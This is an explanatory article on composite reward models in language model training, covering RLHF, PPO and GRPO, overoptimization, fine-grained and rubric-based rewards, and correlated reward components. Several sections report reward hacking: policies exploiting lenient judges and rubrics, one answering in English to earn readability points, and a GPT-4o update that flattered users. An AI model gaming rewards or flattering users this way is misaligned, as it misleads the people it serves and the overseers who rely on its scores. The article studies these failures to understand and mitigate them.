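# Constrained optimization of composite reward models in language model training

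## What is a composite reward, and how can training on it go wrong?

A composite reward is a single number, built from several scores, that developers use to train a language model. A chatbot's developer may want answers that are helpful, harmless, accurate and short, and may have a separate automatic score for each quality. Reinforcement learning trains a model by making its high-scoring responses more likely. It needs one number per response, so the developer has to combine the scores, usually by adding them with fixed weights. In constrained optimization, the developer instead picks a level for one or more of the scores, and training brings each of those scores to its level and keeps it there. A developer may want to hold a score down because most of these scores are imperfect measures of quality, and hard training exposes the imperfections.

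### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known source of such scores is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used it to train a model to summarize Reddit posts. Their procedure has three steps.

First, labellers picked the better of two summaries of the same post, making 64,832 such comparisons in total.

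Next they trained a reward model, a second language model that reads a post and a summary and outputs one number. Training adjusts the reward model to make this loss small:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

In this formula, x is the post, y₁ is the summary the labeller preferred, y₂ is the other summary, r is the reward model's score, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If two summaries have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a person prefers either one. If one scores two points higher, the chance that a person prefers it is about 88%. Only differences between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary, and the team shifted the scale so that human-written summaries averaged zero.

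In the last step, the language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the language model being trained the "policy" because they treat it as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the same method to instructions of many kinds. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses at a time (a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons). They preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. But the labellers' judgments were noisy. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose rankings they had not been trained on about 70% of the time.

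Both teams also put a brake on the policy. Instead of the bare score, the policy receives

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

where π(y | x) is the probability that the current policy gives to response y, and π₀(y | x) is the probability that the starting model gave it. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the model it started from. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty: it deters the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs similar to those on which the reward model learned to judge.

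### PPO and GRPO

Studies of composite rewards mostly use one of two algorithms for the reinforcement learning step. The older is proximal policy optimization (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than expected, and makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. For a language model, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or piece of a word). A value function, typically a second network trained alongside the policy, provides the expectation. PPO also clips each update. Once an action's probability has moved by more than a set fraction (20% in the paper's best setting), moving it further in that direction no longer improves the training objective. Unlike the KL penalty, which limits the total distance from the starting model,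 clipping limits only the change in each update.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, drops the value function. For a language model that function is usually another network about as large as the policy, and it is expensive to run. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with each other. If the rewards in the group are r₁, …, r_G, the advantage of response i is

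Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

that is, the reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Every token in the response gets this same advantage. The KL penalty moves out of the reward and becomes a separate term in the loss, so it does not disturb the comparison.

The DeepSeek team sampled 64 responses per question. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. If half of the 64 are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is correct, its advantage is about +7.9 and the others get about −0.13. If all 64 get the same reward, every advantage is 0 and the policy learns nothing from the question. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes dividing by the standard deviation as a source of bias, since it gives extra influence to questions that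 the policy almost always or almost never gets right.

### Overoptimization

A policy trained against a reward model learns to do whatever raises the score, including things unrelated to quality. Overoptimization is training past the point where a higher reward still means better quality. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and poorly on new ones. In overoptimization, the training signal itself becomes the wrong target past some point.

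Stiennon and colleagues had already seen this with human raters. They trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, labellers liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually higher scores went with worse summaries. For a post about a replacement at work who spent the day watching Netflix, the overoptimized policy's summary began "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" It summarized quite different posts in nearly the same words.

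Two years later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of many training runs, so the three OpenAI researchers replaced them with a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters, whose scores stood for true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against those smaller models. The policy never trained on the gold score, which the researchers used only to measure the result. Later studies keep this arrangement, and the general name for such a held-back measure is the evaluation score.

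The score the policy was chasing kept climbing. The gold score climbed with it for a while, levelled off and fell. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score R to the distance travelled, d, which they defined as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For reinforcement learning the fit was

R(d) = d · (α − β log d)

and for best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy alone and simply keeps the highest-scoring of n responses, it was

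R(d) = d · (α − β d)

This β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. In both formulas, α measures the early gains and β measures the decline that eventually outweighs them. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement learning curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their peaks came later and higher. More preference data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its curve peaked at almost the same distance.

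Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in the gold score to responses unlike any the reward model had learned from. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, and the reward model learned that longer is always better, the policy would keep lengthening its answers well past the length at which the extra words help. If the reward model were merely noisy, then under simple assumptions about the noise, the gold score would rise more slowly than the reward but would still rise.

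In these experiments, the popular KL penalty did not raise the gold score available at a given distance from the initial policy. It only made the policy stop sooner, much like ending the run early. The paper notes that this finding may depend on its training settings. A broader limit is that the experiment leaves out any gap between what labellers choose and what people want, because the gold model is itself only a model of human preferences.

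Newer models show the same pattern. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained Google's small open model Gemma2-2B with plain PPO. After one pass through the data, its answers won 0.37% of comparisons with the starting model's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following scored by a judge model. An unchanged model would score 50%. The average answer had also more than doubled in length. When the team raised the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, the reward went down and the win rate went up. This fits the early-stopping account, since a stronger penalty leaves the policy closer to the starting model after a run of fixed length. Capping the reward had a similar effect.

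How far a policy can safely move from its starting point also depends on how much data the reward model was trained on. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Under their theory, the KL budget should grow in step with log M, so ten times the data raises it by only about 2.3 units of KL divergence. A plain logarithm fits their measurements nearly as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. They tested best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled responses, but did not train a policy.

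### From one reward to a weighted sum

With several component rewards r₁, …, rₙ, the standard composite is the weighted sum

r(x, y) = w₁ r₁(x, y) + w₂ r₂(x, y) + … + wₙ rₙ(x, y)

with every weight fixed before training starts. The KL penalty then comes off the total as before. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, the first study of overoptimization in composite rewards, note why developers like this arrangement: separate components give a finer picture of the policy's behaviour, and a developer can retrain or replace one without touching the others. The components need not be reward models. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training an AI agent, describes a sum that starts with correctness at a weight of 1, adds a reward for grounding, and subtracts penalties for cost, redundancy and actions. It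 also points out a weakness of any such sum: each term pays out on its own. The agent collected its grounding points whether or not its answer was correct.

A developer has to choose the weight of each component, and raising a weight can lower that component's score. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of language models that write process models (structured descriptions of a workflow), tested a reward that gave syntax 60% of the total weight. The syntax score was 0.662, compared with 0.926 under the reward without that emphasis. The policy had collapsed into a narrow set of outputs, most of which broke the syntax rules. Changing the weights did affect the results of one of the models tested, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, though not always in the intended direction. So developers usually have to find good weights by trial and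 error, with a separate training run for each attempt.

Adding a component also changes the influence of the existing ones. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, then began withdrawing it three days later because the model had started to flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had introduced a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the company believed that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish how it weighted the rewards, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new one contributed.

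Moskovitz and colleagues observe that even well-chosen weights are good only for a particular length of training. Early in a run, all the components may track quality, and the weights mainly decide which of them improves fastest. Later, one component may have passed its useful range, and its weight then pushes the policy toward worse output. Weights that performed best in short runs can therefore do worse than others in a long one.

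The sum also doesn't show how each component scored. With two components at equal weight, a response that scores 0.9 and 0.1 earns the same reward as one that scores 0.5 on both. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* that this steers training toward whichever components are easiest to raise. A developer can log the components separately, but the policy learns only from the total, which can rise while one component falls.

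Early stopping, the obvious defence against overoptimization, works badly when the component rewards stop tracking quality at different times. Suppose a brevity reward stops tracking quality after 2,000 training steps and a factual-accuracy reward after 8,000. Stopping at 2,000 gives up most of the improvement available from the accuracy reward, while stopping at 8,000 lets answers get too short for 6,000 steps. Aouad and colleagues' result suggests that such mismatches will be common, since reward models trained on different amounts of data should support different KL budgets, but the policy has only one distance from its starting model.

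Moskovitz and colleagues proposed giving each component its own stopping point within a single run. Training raises a component to a set threshold, then holds it there while the others continue. Ideally the threshold sits at the component's proxy point, the value beyond which raising it further lowers the evaluation score. Lagrange multipliers replace the fixed weights. These are weights that training adjusts according to how far each component is from its threshold. The KL penalty in their experiments already worked this way, with a coefficient that rose when the policy had strayed too far and fell otherwise. Finding the right thresholds requires at least some access to the evaluation score.

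## How does training with a separate reward model for each kind of error work?

To hold each component reward at its own threshold, a developer needs a separate score for each component, but standard RLHF gives each response only one overall score. A long answer may contain a false sentence, a digression and an omission, and a single low score doesn't identify which of them to fix. In 2023 Wu, Hu and colleagues proposed an alternative, fine-grained RLHF, in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They collected judgements on each kind of error, trained a reward model for each, and rewarded the policy right after the stretch of text being scored.

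### Collecting the judgements

Their main experiment used T5-large, a small Google language model, to answer ambiguous factual questions from Wikipedia passages supplied with each question. (Who was prime minister of Canada in 1920? Both Robert Borden and Arthur Meighen, since one succeeded the other that year.) The team first fine-tuned the model on 1,000 human-written answers. This starting model then answered the remaining questions, and 15 screened workers marked its errors. There were three categories:

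- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text
- facts that the passages contradict or do not support
- missing information that the passages contain

For the first two kinds of error, workers highlighted the offending words. For the third, they marked the sentences in the passage that the answer should have used. They did not fact-check text they had already marked as irrelevant, so no words received both labels. They also wrote a corrected version of each answer.

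Two workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed much more often on whether a given piece of text contained one. They agreed on 83% of sub-sentences (the pieces between commas or semicolons) for relevance, 92% of sentences for facts, and 85% of whole answers for completeness. The team chose the length of text each reward model would score based on these agreement rates. Marking errors took about six minutes per question, the same as the usual method of comparing four answers.

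### Three reward models and one sum

The relevance model reads the question and the answer, and gives each sub-sentence +1 if it finds no error and −1 if it finds one. The factuality model does the same for each sentence, and also reads the passages. The completeness model gives one score to the whole answer. The team trained it on pairs of answers, like an ordinary reward model, but built the pairs automatically by checking which answer covered more of the material in the corrected version.

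None of the three reward models is very accurate. On new answers, the relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly, and the factuality model 77.8% of sentences. The completeness model picked the better answer in 70.9% of pairs. An ordinary reward model trained on the same workers' overall preferences picked the preferred answer in only 57.2% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that narrow questions are easier to judge than overall quality, but the completeness pairs were built automatically and may also be more regular than human choices.

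During PPO training, the reward for the token at position t is

rₜ = Σₖ Σⱼ 1[t = Tₖⱼ] · wₖ Rₖ(x, y, j) − β · log( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π₀(aₜ | sₜ) )

Here aₜ is the token and sₜ is everything before it. Rₖ(x, y, j) is the score that reward model k gives the j-th segment of the answer, and Tₖⱼ is the position of that segment's last token. The bracket equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere, so most tokens receive only the KL penalty. The fixed weights wₖ were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness.

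The paper illustrates this with a two-sentence answer that begins "It takes longer for water to boil at high altitudes" and then explains that the boiling point is lower there. The first sentence is relevant but false, so it gets 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The second is relevant and true, and the answer is complete, so the policy receives 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.1 at the end. Ordinary RLHF would give the whole answer a single score, −0.35 in this example.

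Since each segment receives its own reward, these rewards also affect length. A sub-sentence that passes the relevance check with probability p adds 0.3 × (2p − 1) on average, which is positive only if p is above one half. About 51% of the starting model's sub-sentences passed, so extra text added almost nothing to the relevance reward. But about 75% of its sentences passed the factuality check, so at that rate each further sentence added an average of 0.25 to the factuality reward.

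### Does it beat a single score?

A side experiment on toxic language tested only the timing of rewards. The policy, GPT-2 large, continued sentences from the web that tend to provoke toxic text. The only reward came from Perspective, a toxicity detector that scores text from 0 to 1. One policy received a single reward at the end, equal to one minus the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in toxicity that sentence caused. These drops add up to the same total as the single reward, apart from a constant, so the two rewards differ only in when they arrive.

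The team sampled four continuations per prompt and recorded the toxicity score of the most toxic one. These scores averaged 0.192 for the untrained model, 0.130 with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Sentence rewards also kept the text more fluent than the single reward did. DExperts, an earlier method that steers word choice during generation, reached 0.136 but with much less fluent text. The comparison between the two rewards calls for caution because the team tuned the runs separately. The single-reward run had a KL coefficient three times as high, and higher coefficients went with higher toxicity in their tuning. Caution is also needed because Perspective supplied both the reward and the final toxicity scores, so the experiment could not have detected overoptimization.

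In question answering, the main comparison was with ordinary RLHF, which trains on overall preferences. Human annotators compared the two policies' answers to 200 test questions and judged the fine-grained policy's answer more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%, with the rest tied. Fine-grained training also had a modest lead in overall quality, with its answer preferred in 30.5% of cases and the ordinary RLHF answer in 24.5%, although ordinary RLHF had trained directly on such preferences. The factuality model classified 81.6% of the fine-grained policy's sentences as free of factual errors, against 78.1% for ordinary RLHF and 74.9% for the starting model. Fine-grained training did not improve relevance over the starting model, and ordinary RLHF made it worse.

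### Changing one weight, removing one model

Wu and colleagues then varied the relevance weight and kept the other two fixed. The table shows results on the test questions. ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written answer, is the only score in the table that the policy did not train on.

| Relevance weight | Relevant sub-sentences | Correct sentences | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length |
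|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 48.99 | 74.9 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 49.93 | 98.7 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 48.72 | 109.6 |

Raising the relevance weight from 0.3 to 0.4 lowered factual accuracy by more than five points, although the factuality weight had not changed. According to the paper, this happens because the relevance model penalizes background information, so a policy trained with a high relevance weight answers the question directly instead of copying from the passages. Direct answers contained more than 80% of the factual errors that workers had marked. The relevance model's mistakes add to the conflict between relevance and factuality. All 20 that the team examined concerned background information, some of which the workers had considered relevant.

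The second test removed one reward model at a time. Its results come from a different set of questions, so they can be compared only with each other.

| Reward models in training | Relevant sub-sentences | Correct sentences | Completeness | ROUGE | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.065 | 43.13 | 96.7 |
| All three | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 44.29 | 101.8 |
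| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 38.52 | 179.3 |
| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 43.18 | 78.1 |
| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 43.61 | 93.9 |

Without the relevance model, the policy copied large parts of the passages. Asked what it cost to raise the wrecked cruise ship Costa Concordia, it recounted the whole salvage operation and then gave the total cost twice. Without the factuality model, it answered in one sentence, wrongly giving the cost of the entire disaster as the cost of raising the ship. Removing the completeness model hurt the answers least, probably because the factuality reward already encouraged the policy to use the passages.

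The run without the relevance reward seems to have overoptimized the completeness reward. That reward was nearly three times as high as in the full run, while ROUGE fell below the starting model's level. ROUGE is a crude evaluation score, but the sample answers are consistent with it. So the value at which a component reward stops being useful can depend on which other rewards are present.

The conflict also appeared within a single run. With all three reward models, relevance rose quickly for about 250 steps and then declined, while completeness fell and then recovered. Factuality rose throughout. Relevance and completeness resemble precision and recall, and improving one tends to lower the other (a later section covers correlated and conflicting components), so the fall in relevance doesn't show that it had reached a proxy point. The team also chose its final policy by the highest validation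 reward rather than a separate measure of quality, so the results don't show whether any component was over-optimized.

These results qualify one of the main attractions of separate reward models, that a developer can replace one without changing the others. The others need no retraining, but the policy's scores on them will shift, and the old weights may no longer work well. Wu and colleagues found their weights by a grid search over those for relevance and completeness, and a training run took about 15 hours on two GPUs.

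### Sparrow: a model for preferences and a model for rules

DeepMind had combined separate reward models a year earlier in Sparrow, a dialogue agent built on its 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022) describes two tasks used to collect training data from human raters. In one, raters chose the best of several replies, and their choices trained a preference model. In the other, raters saw one of 23 rules, such as a ban on threats or on financial advice, and tried to make the agent break it. Those conversations trained a rule model, a single network that takes a dialogue and the text of one rule as input and estimates the probability that the agent broke the rule.

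As in the later work, asking raters narrow questions produced better data. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance, was 0.53 when they judged specific rules and 0.37 when they judged harm in general. A classifier given the specific rules also detected violations better than a general one trained on the same dialogues (0.85 against 0.77 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5). Even when trained on half the data, it did better than the general classifier trained on all of it.

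For reinforcement learning, the team averaged the rule scores and added the preference score, along with small programmed rewards for valid and concise replies. They first rescaled the preference and rule scores by their running means and standard deviations, because otherwise the score with the wider range would have carried more weight than intended. When the team trained on preferences alone, raters liked the replies much more, but the agent broke more rules. Adding the rule reward reduced violations, as did training on adversarial conversations. The final system, which also generated eight candidate replies and picked the one the preference and rule models together rated best, broke the targeted rule in 8% of adversarial conversations.

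Separate rules also let the team see where training had failed, which an overall harm score could not have shown. Sparrow resisted attempts to make it break most rules, but not those against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, and medical or legal advice. Glaese and colleagues had collected less data on these rules to protect the raters' well-being, and they suspect this was one cause.

### Rubrics: a new checklist for every prompt

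Sparrow's rules and Wu and colleagues' error types were the same for every prompt. A rubric is a list of criteria written for one prompt, and a judge, usually a general-purpose language model, checks the response against it. This does away with training a reward model for each criterion. *Rubrics as Rewards*, by Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) of the data company Scale AI, applied the idea to medicine and science. A language model read an expert-style reference answer to each question and wrote a rubric, with about seven or eight items on average. It labelled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets:

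r(x, y) = Σⱼ wⱼ cⱼ(x, y) / Σⱼ wⱼ

where cⱼ is 1 if the judge finds criterion j met and 0 if not. The weights were 1.0 for essential items, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls avoided.

One of the questions is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The rubric has two essential items, three important ones, one optional item and one pitfall, with a total weight of 5.3. One essential item is to recommend a safe dose of about 150 mEq over the first four hours. A response that omits the dose but meets every other item still scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of summed rubrics, because a policy can make up for a missed critical criterion by meeting easier ones.

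Gunjal's team also tried having the judge combine the criteria itself, by reading the whole rubric and giving one mark from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with grading criteria written by physicians, it beat training on a judge's mark without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and that evaluation, which may have inflated the result. The gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with fixed answers, was 7%. The drawback is that a single mark doesn't show which criteria a response failed.

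It is unclear how much the weights mattered. In a smaller test, policies scored 37.2% on HealthBench when trained with the importance labels and 38.8% when trained without them. Gunjal and colleagues call the difference minimal.

Most rubric methods score only the finished response, so they lose the dense feedback of fine-grained RLHF. *Breaking the Long Horizon* (2026) restores that feedback for long documents by splitting the text into sections and scoring each on adherence to the outline, coherence with earlier text, and relevance to the question. The reward is the plain average of the three scores, and GRPO compares alternative versions of the same section.

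### Overoptimizing a checklist

Splitting quality into criteria does not stop a policy from exploiting the judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with GPT-4o-mini as judge and checked its decisions against a panel of three stronger models. Every 25 steps, they measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met were rejected by all three panel members. This share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge gave credit for meeting half of a two-part requirement, for claims that the response only implied, or for text on roughly the right topic. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

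A better judge did not fix the flaws in the rubrics. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained policy to the starting model, but equally strong judges without it preferred the starting model. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this happened because most criteria reward the presence of something, which favours long answers with many claims. Wu and colleagues' policy had changed in the same way when nothing penalized irrelevant text.

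Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) proposed a simple countermeasure in *Rubric Dropout*. At each training step, the method removes a random fraction f of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and computes the weighted share from the rest. A stock phrase that satisfies "well-organized" raises the reward only on steps that keep that criterion. The method scores all responses to the same prompt on the same reduced rubric because GRPO compares them with each other. The judge still marks every criterion in one call, so the method requires no extra judging.

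Dropout leaves the balance between criteria unchanged on average. Let δₖ be the amount by which a response's mark on criterion k exceeds the group average, so that its total lead is Σₖ wₖ δₖ. If each criterion disappears independently with probability f, then

average lead = (1 − f) · Σₖ wₖ δₖ

variance of lead = f(1 − f) · Σₖ wₖ² δₖ²

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels a common factor such as 1 − f and leaves the added noise as the main effect. Suppose f is one half and two responses each lead by 6 points. The variance of the lead is 9 if it comes from a single criterion, but 1.5 if it comes from six criteria worth a point each. Responses that are better in many ways therefore give a steadier signal than those that exploit one item. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation only as intuition.

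Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and f is one half, all three disappear together only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the requirement disappears half the time.

The team trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and every 20 steps had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade their answers to separate test questions. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's medical score under the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Dropping half the criteria raised the average score late in training (steps 400 to 600) from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Block Dropout added 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on the model and subject.

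The science result is more reliable than the medical one. Nearly every setting had only one run. The team repeated only plain dropout, on a smaller medical model, and the two runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, a gap larger than the whole medical gain. The method may also fail when there are few rewards and some are very easy to earn, as Li, Woo and colleagues found with three rewards in *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026).

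Even in science, dropout only slowed the decline. With dropout, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 without it. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have kept a score of 67.5%, about ten points above dropout's late average. But finding that peak requires the stronger judge, which costs 20 times as much as the training judge.

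## What happens when component rewards are correlated or in conflict?

Component rewards that score the same responses are rarely independent. In Wu and colleagues' question-answering experiments, relevance tended to fall as completeness rose. Scores on near-duplicate rubric criteria, by contrast, rise and fall together. Adding up related components can cause three problems. A high score on one component can make up for a low score on another. One component can influence the sum far more than expected from its weight. Several components can also share a flaw, in which case their agreement is little evidence that a response is good.

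### A high score can make up for a low one

The medical rubric in the previous section gave 0.81 to a response that left out the dose. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls this compensation, meaning that high scores on some components offset a low score on another. For example, with equal weights, a response that scores 0.95 for helpfulness and 0.20 for accuracy has a higher sum than one that scores 0.55 on both (1.15 against 1.10).

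Giving helpfulness less than about 47% of the total weight would put the balanced response ahead in this pair. But a third response with the scores reversed, 0.20 for helpfulness and 0.95 for accuracy, beats the balanced response whenever helpfulness gets less than about 53% of the weight. So whatever the weights, at least one of the lopsided responses beats the balanced one. A rule that ranks responses by their lower score, or one that requires at least 0.5 on both, would pick the balanced response.

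Compensation can happen whether or not the components are correlated, but correlation affects how often. If two components nearly always rise together, the policy produces few responses that score high on one and low on the other, so training has few such responses to reward.

### One component can dominate the sum

Equal weights do not give components equal influence. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be the standard deviations of two weighted components across the responses to a prompt, and ρ the correlation between them. For their sum S = r₁ + r₂,

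Cov(S, r₁) = σ₁² + ρσ₁σ₂

Var(S) = σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂

Dividing the covariance by both standard deviations gives the correlation between the sum and the first component:

corr(S, r₁) = ( σ₁ + ρσ₂ ) / √( σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂ )

Here are the results for equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 3.

| Correlation between components | Sum with first component | Sum with second component |
|---|---|---|
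| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| −0.5 | −0.19 | 0.94 |

In the last row, choosing responses with a high sum lowers the first component, even though that component counts positively toward the sum. This happens whenever ρ is below −σ₁/σ₂, which is −1/3 here. Negative correlations are likely when goals compete, as helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes do (a later section covers that case).

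GRPO has the same problem, because its advantage is the summed reward, shifted and rescaled within each group. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved the general formula for any number of rewards and showed the effect in translation. They trained small models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, rewarding accuracy and readability separately. In the training run for which they plotted the rewards' spread, readability varied more than accuracy throughout. With GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, it answered in simple English instead of Japanese and earned a readability score of 0.99. A judge model preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time. A Japanese model, Sarashina, also lost accuracy under GRPO, but the judge still preferred its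 translations 66% of the time.

MO-GRPO divides each reward by its standard deviation before adding them. With this method, Llama's accuracy and readability both rose slightly, to 0.66 and 0.69, and its win rate was 68.8%. When there are two standardized rewards with correlation ρ, each one's correlation with the sum is √((1 + ρ)/2), which is never negative. With three, a reward's correlation with the sum can be negative. For example, if two rewards have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and each has a correlation of −0.6 with the third, the third's correlation with the sum is −0.13.

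Ichihara and colleagues also tested a simpler problem, a choice among 50 options with three noisy rewards, two of them negatively correlated. GRPO learned the less variable rewards slowly or not at all, while MO-GRPO learned all three. But the same option was best for every reward, and the negative correlation came from the noise. The test therefore shows that a more variable reward can slow or prevent learning of a less variable one, but not what happens when goals truly conflict.

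### Overlapping components count twice

Positive correlation also changes how much influence each component has. If two of three components measure nearly the same thing, the sum counts that thing twice. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo et al., 2026) reports such correlations from training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. The reward weights were 1 for accuracy, 0.5 for format and 0.3 for length. The format and length rewards counted only if the accuracy reward was above zero, so the three tended to rise and fall together. The average correlations during training were 0.64 between accuracy and each of the others, and 0.80 between format and length.

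For standardized rewards, the covariance between the weighted sum and component k is

wₖ + Σⱼ wⱼ ρⱼₖ

where the sum runs over the other components. With these correlations it comes to about 1.51 for accuracy, 1.38 for format and 1.34 for length. The developers had asked for accuracy to count more than three times as much as length, but the sum tracked the two almost equally.

Whether the overlap between correlated rewards needs correcting depends on what the weights mean. If a developer wants to maximize 1 × accuracy + 0.5 × format + 0.3 × length, the weighted sum of the unstandardized rewards already does that, and the overlap is harmless. If the 0.3 is meant to apply only to what the length reward doesn't share with the others, the overlap gives length more weight than intended. Olaleye and colleagues adopted the second reading and tried whitening, a transformation that makes the components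 uncorrelated before the weights apply. They compared it with the method from *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which standardizes each reward separately but leaves the correlations in place.

Whitening raised the total training reward in all ten paired runs with three or four rewards. It did not improve accuracy on new questions. With three rewards the score was 0.438, against 0.446 for GDPO, and with four it was about 0.03 lower. (The whitening runs also standardized across the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group, so the comparison mixes two changes.)

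Correlation also affects the size of each GRPO update. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) points out that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the total reward, which depends on the covariances between components. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 3, a response three points above the group's average total gets an advantage of 0.83 if ρ is 0.5, and 1.13 if ρ is −0.5. So, other things equal, GRPO makes larger updates on prompts where the components conflict. The paper's method replaces the covariances in the denominator with correlations, so that a component with a wide range doesn't control the step size. Across four coding benchmarks, it raised the average share of problems solved by 0.8 to 4.2 percentage points over GRPO, depending on model size. The method changes how much each prompt counts, but not the balance between components within a prompt.

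### Conflicting gradients

Correlation describes scores on a set of responses. Training changes the policy's parameters, and components can conflict there too. The gradient of a component is the direction of parameter change that raises it fastest. If g₁ and g₂ are the gradients of two weighted components, a small step along g₁ + g₂ changes the first component in proportion to

|g₁|² + |g₁| |g₂| cos θ

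where θ is the angle between them. A negative cosine means that the gradients conflict. If the gradients have lengths 1 and 3 and the cosine is −0.5, the result is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the first component falls. The condition is the same as before, with gradient lengths in place of standard deviations.

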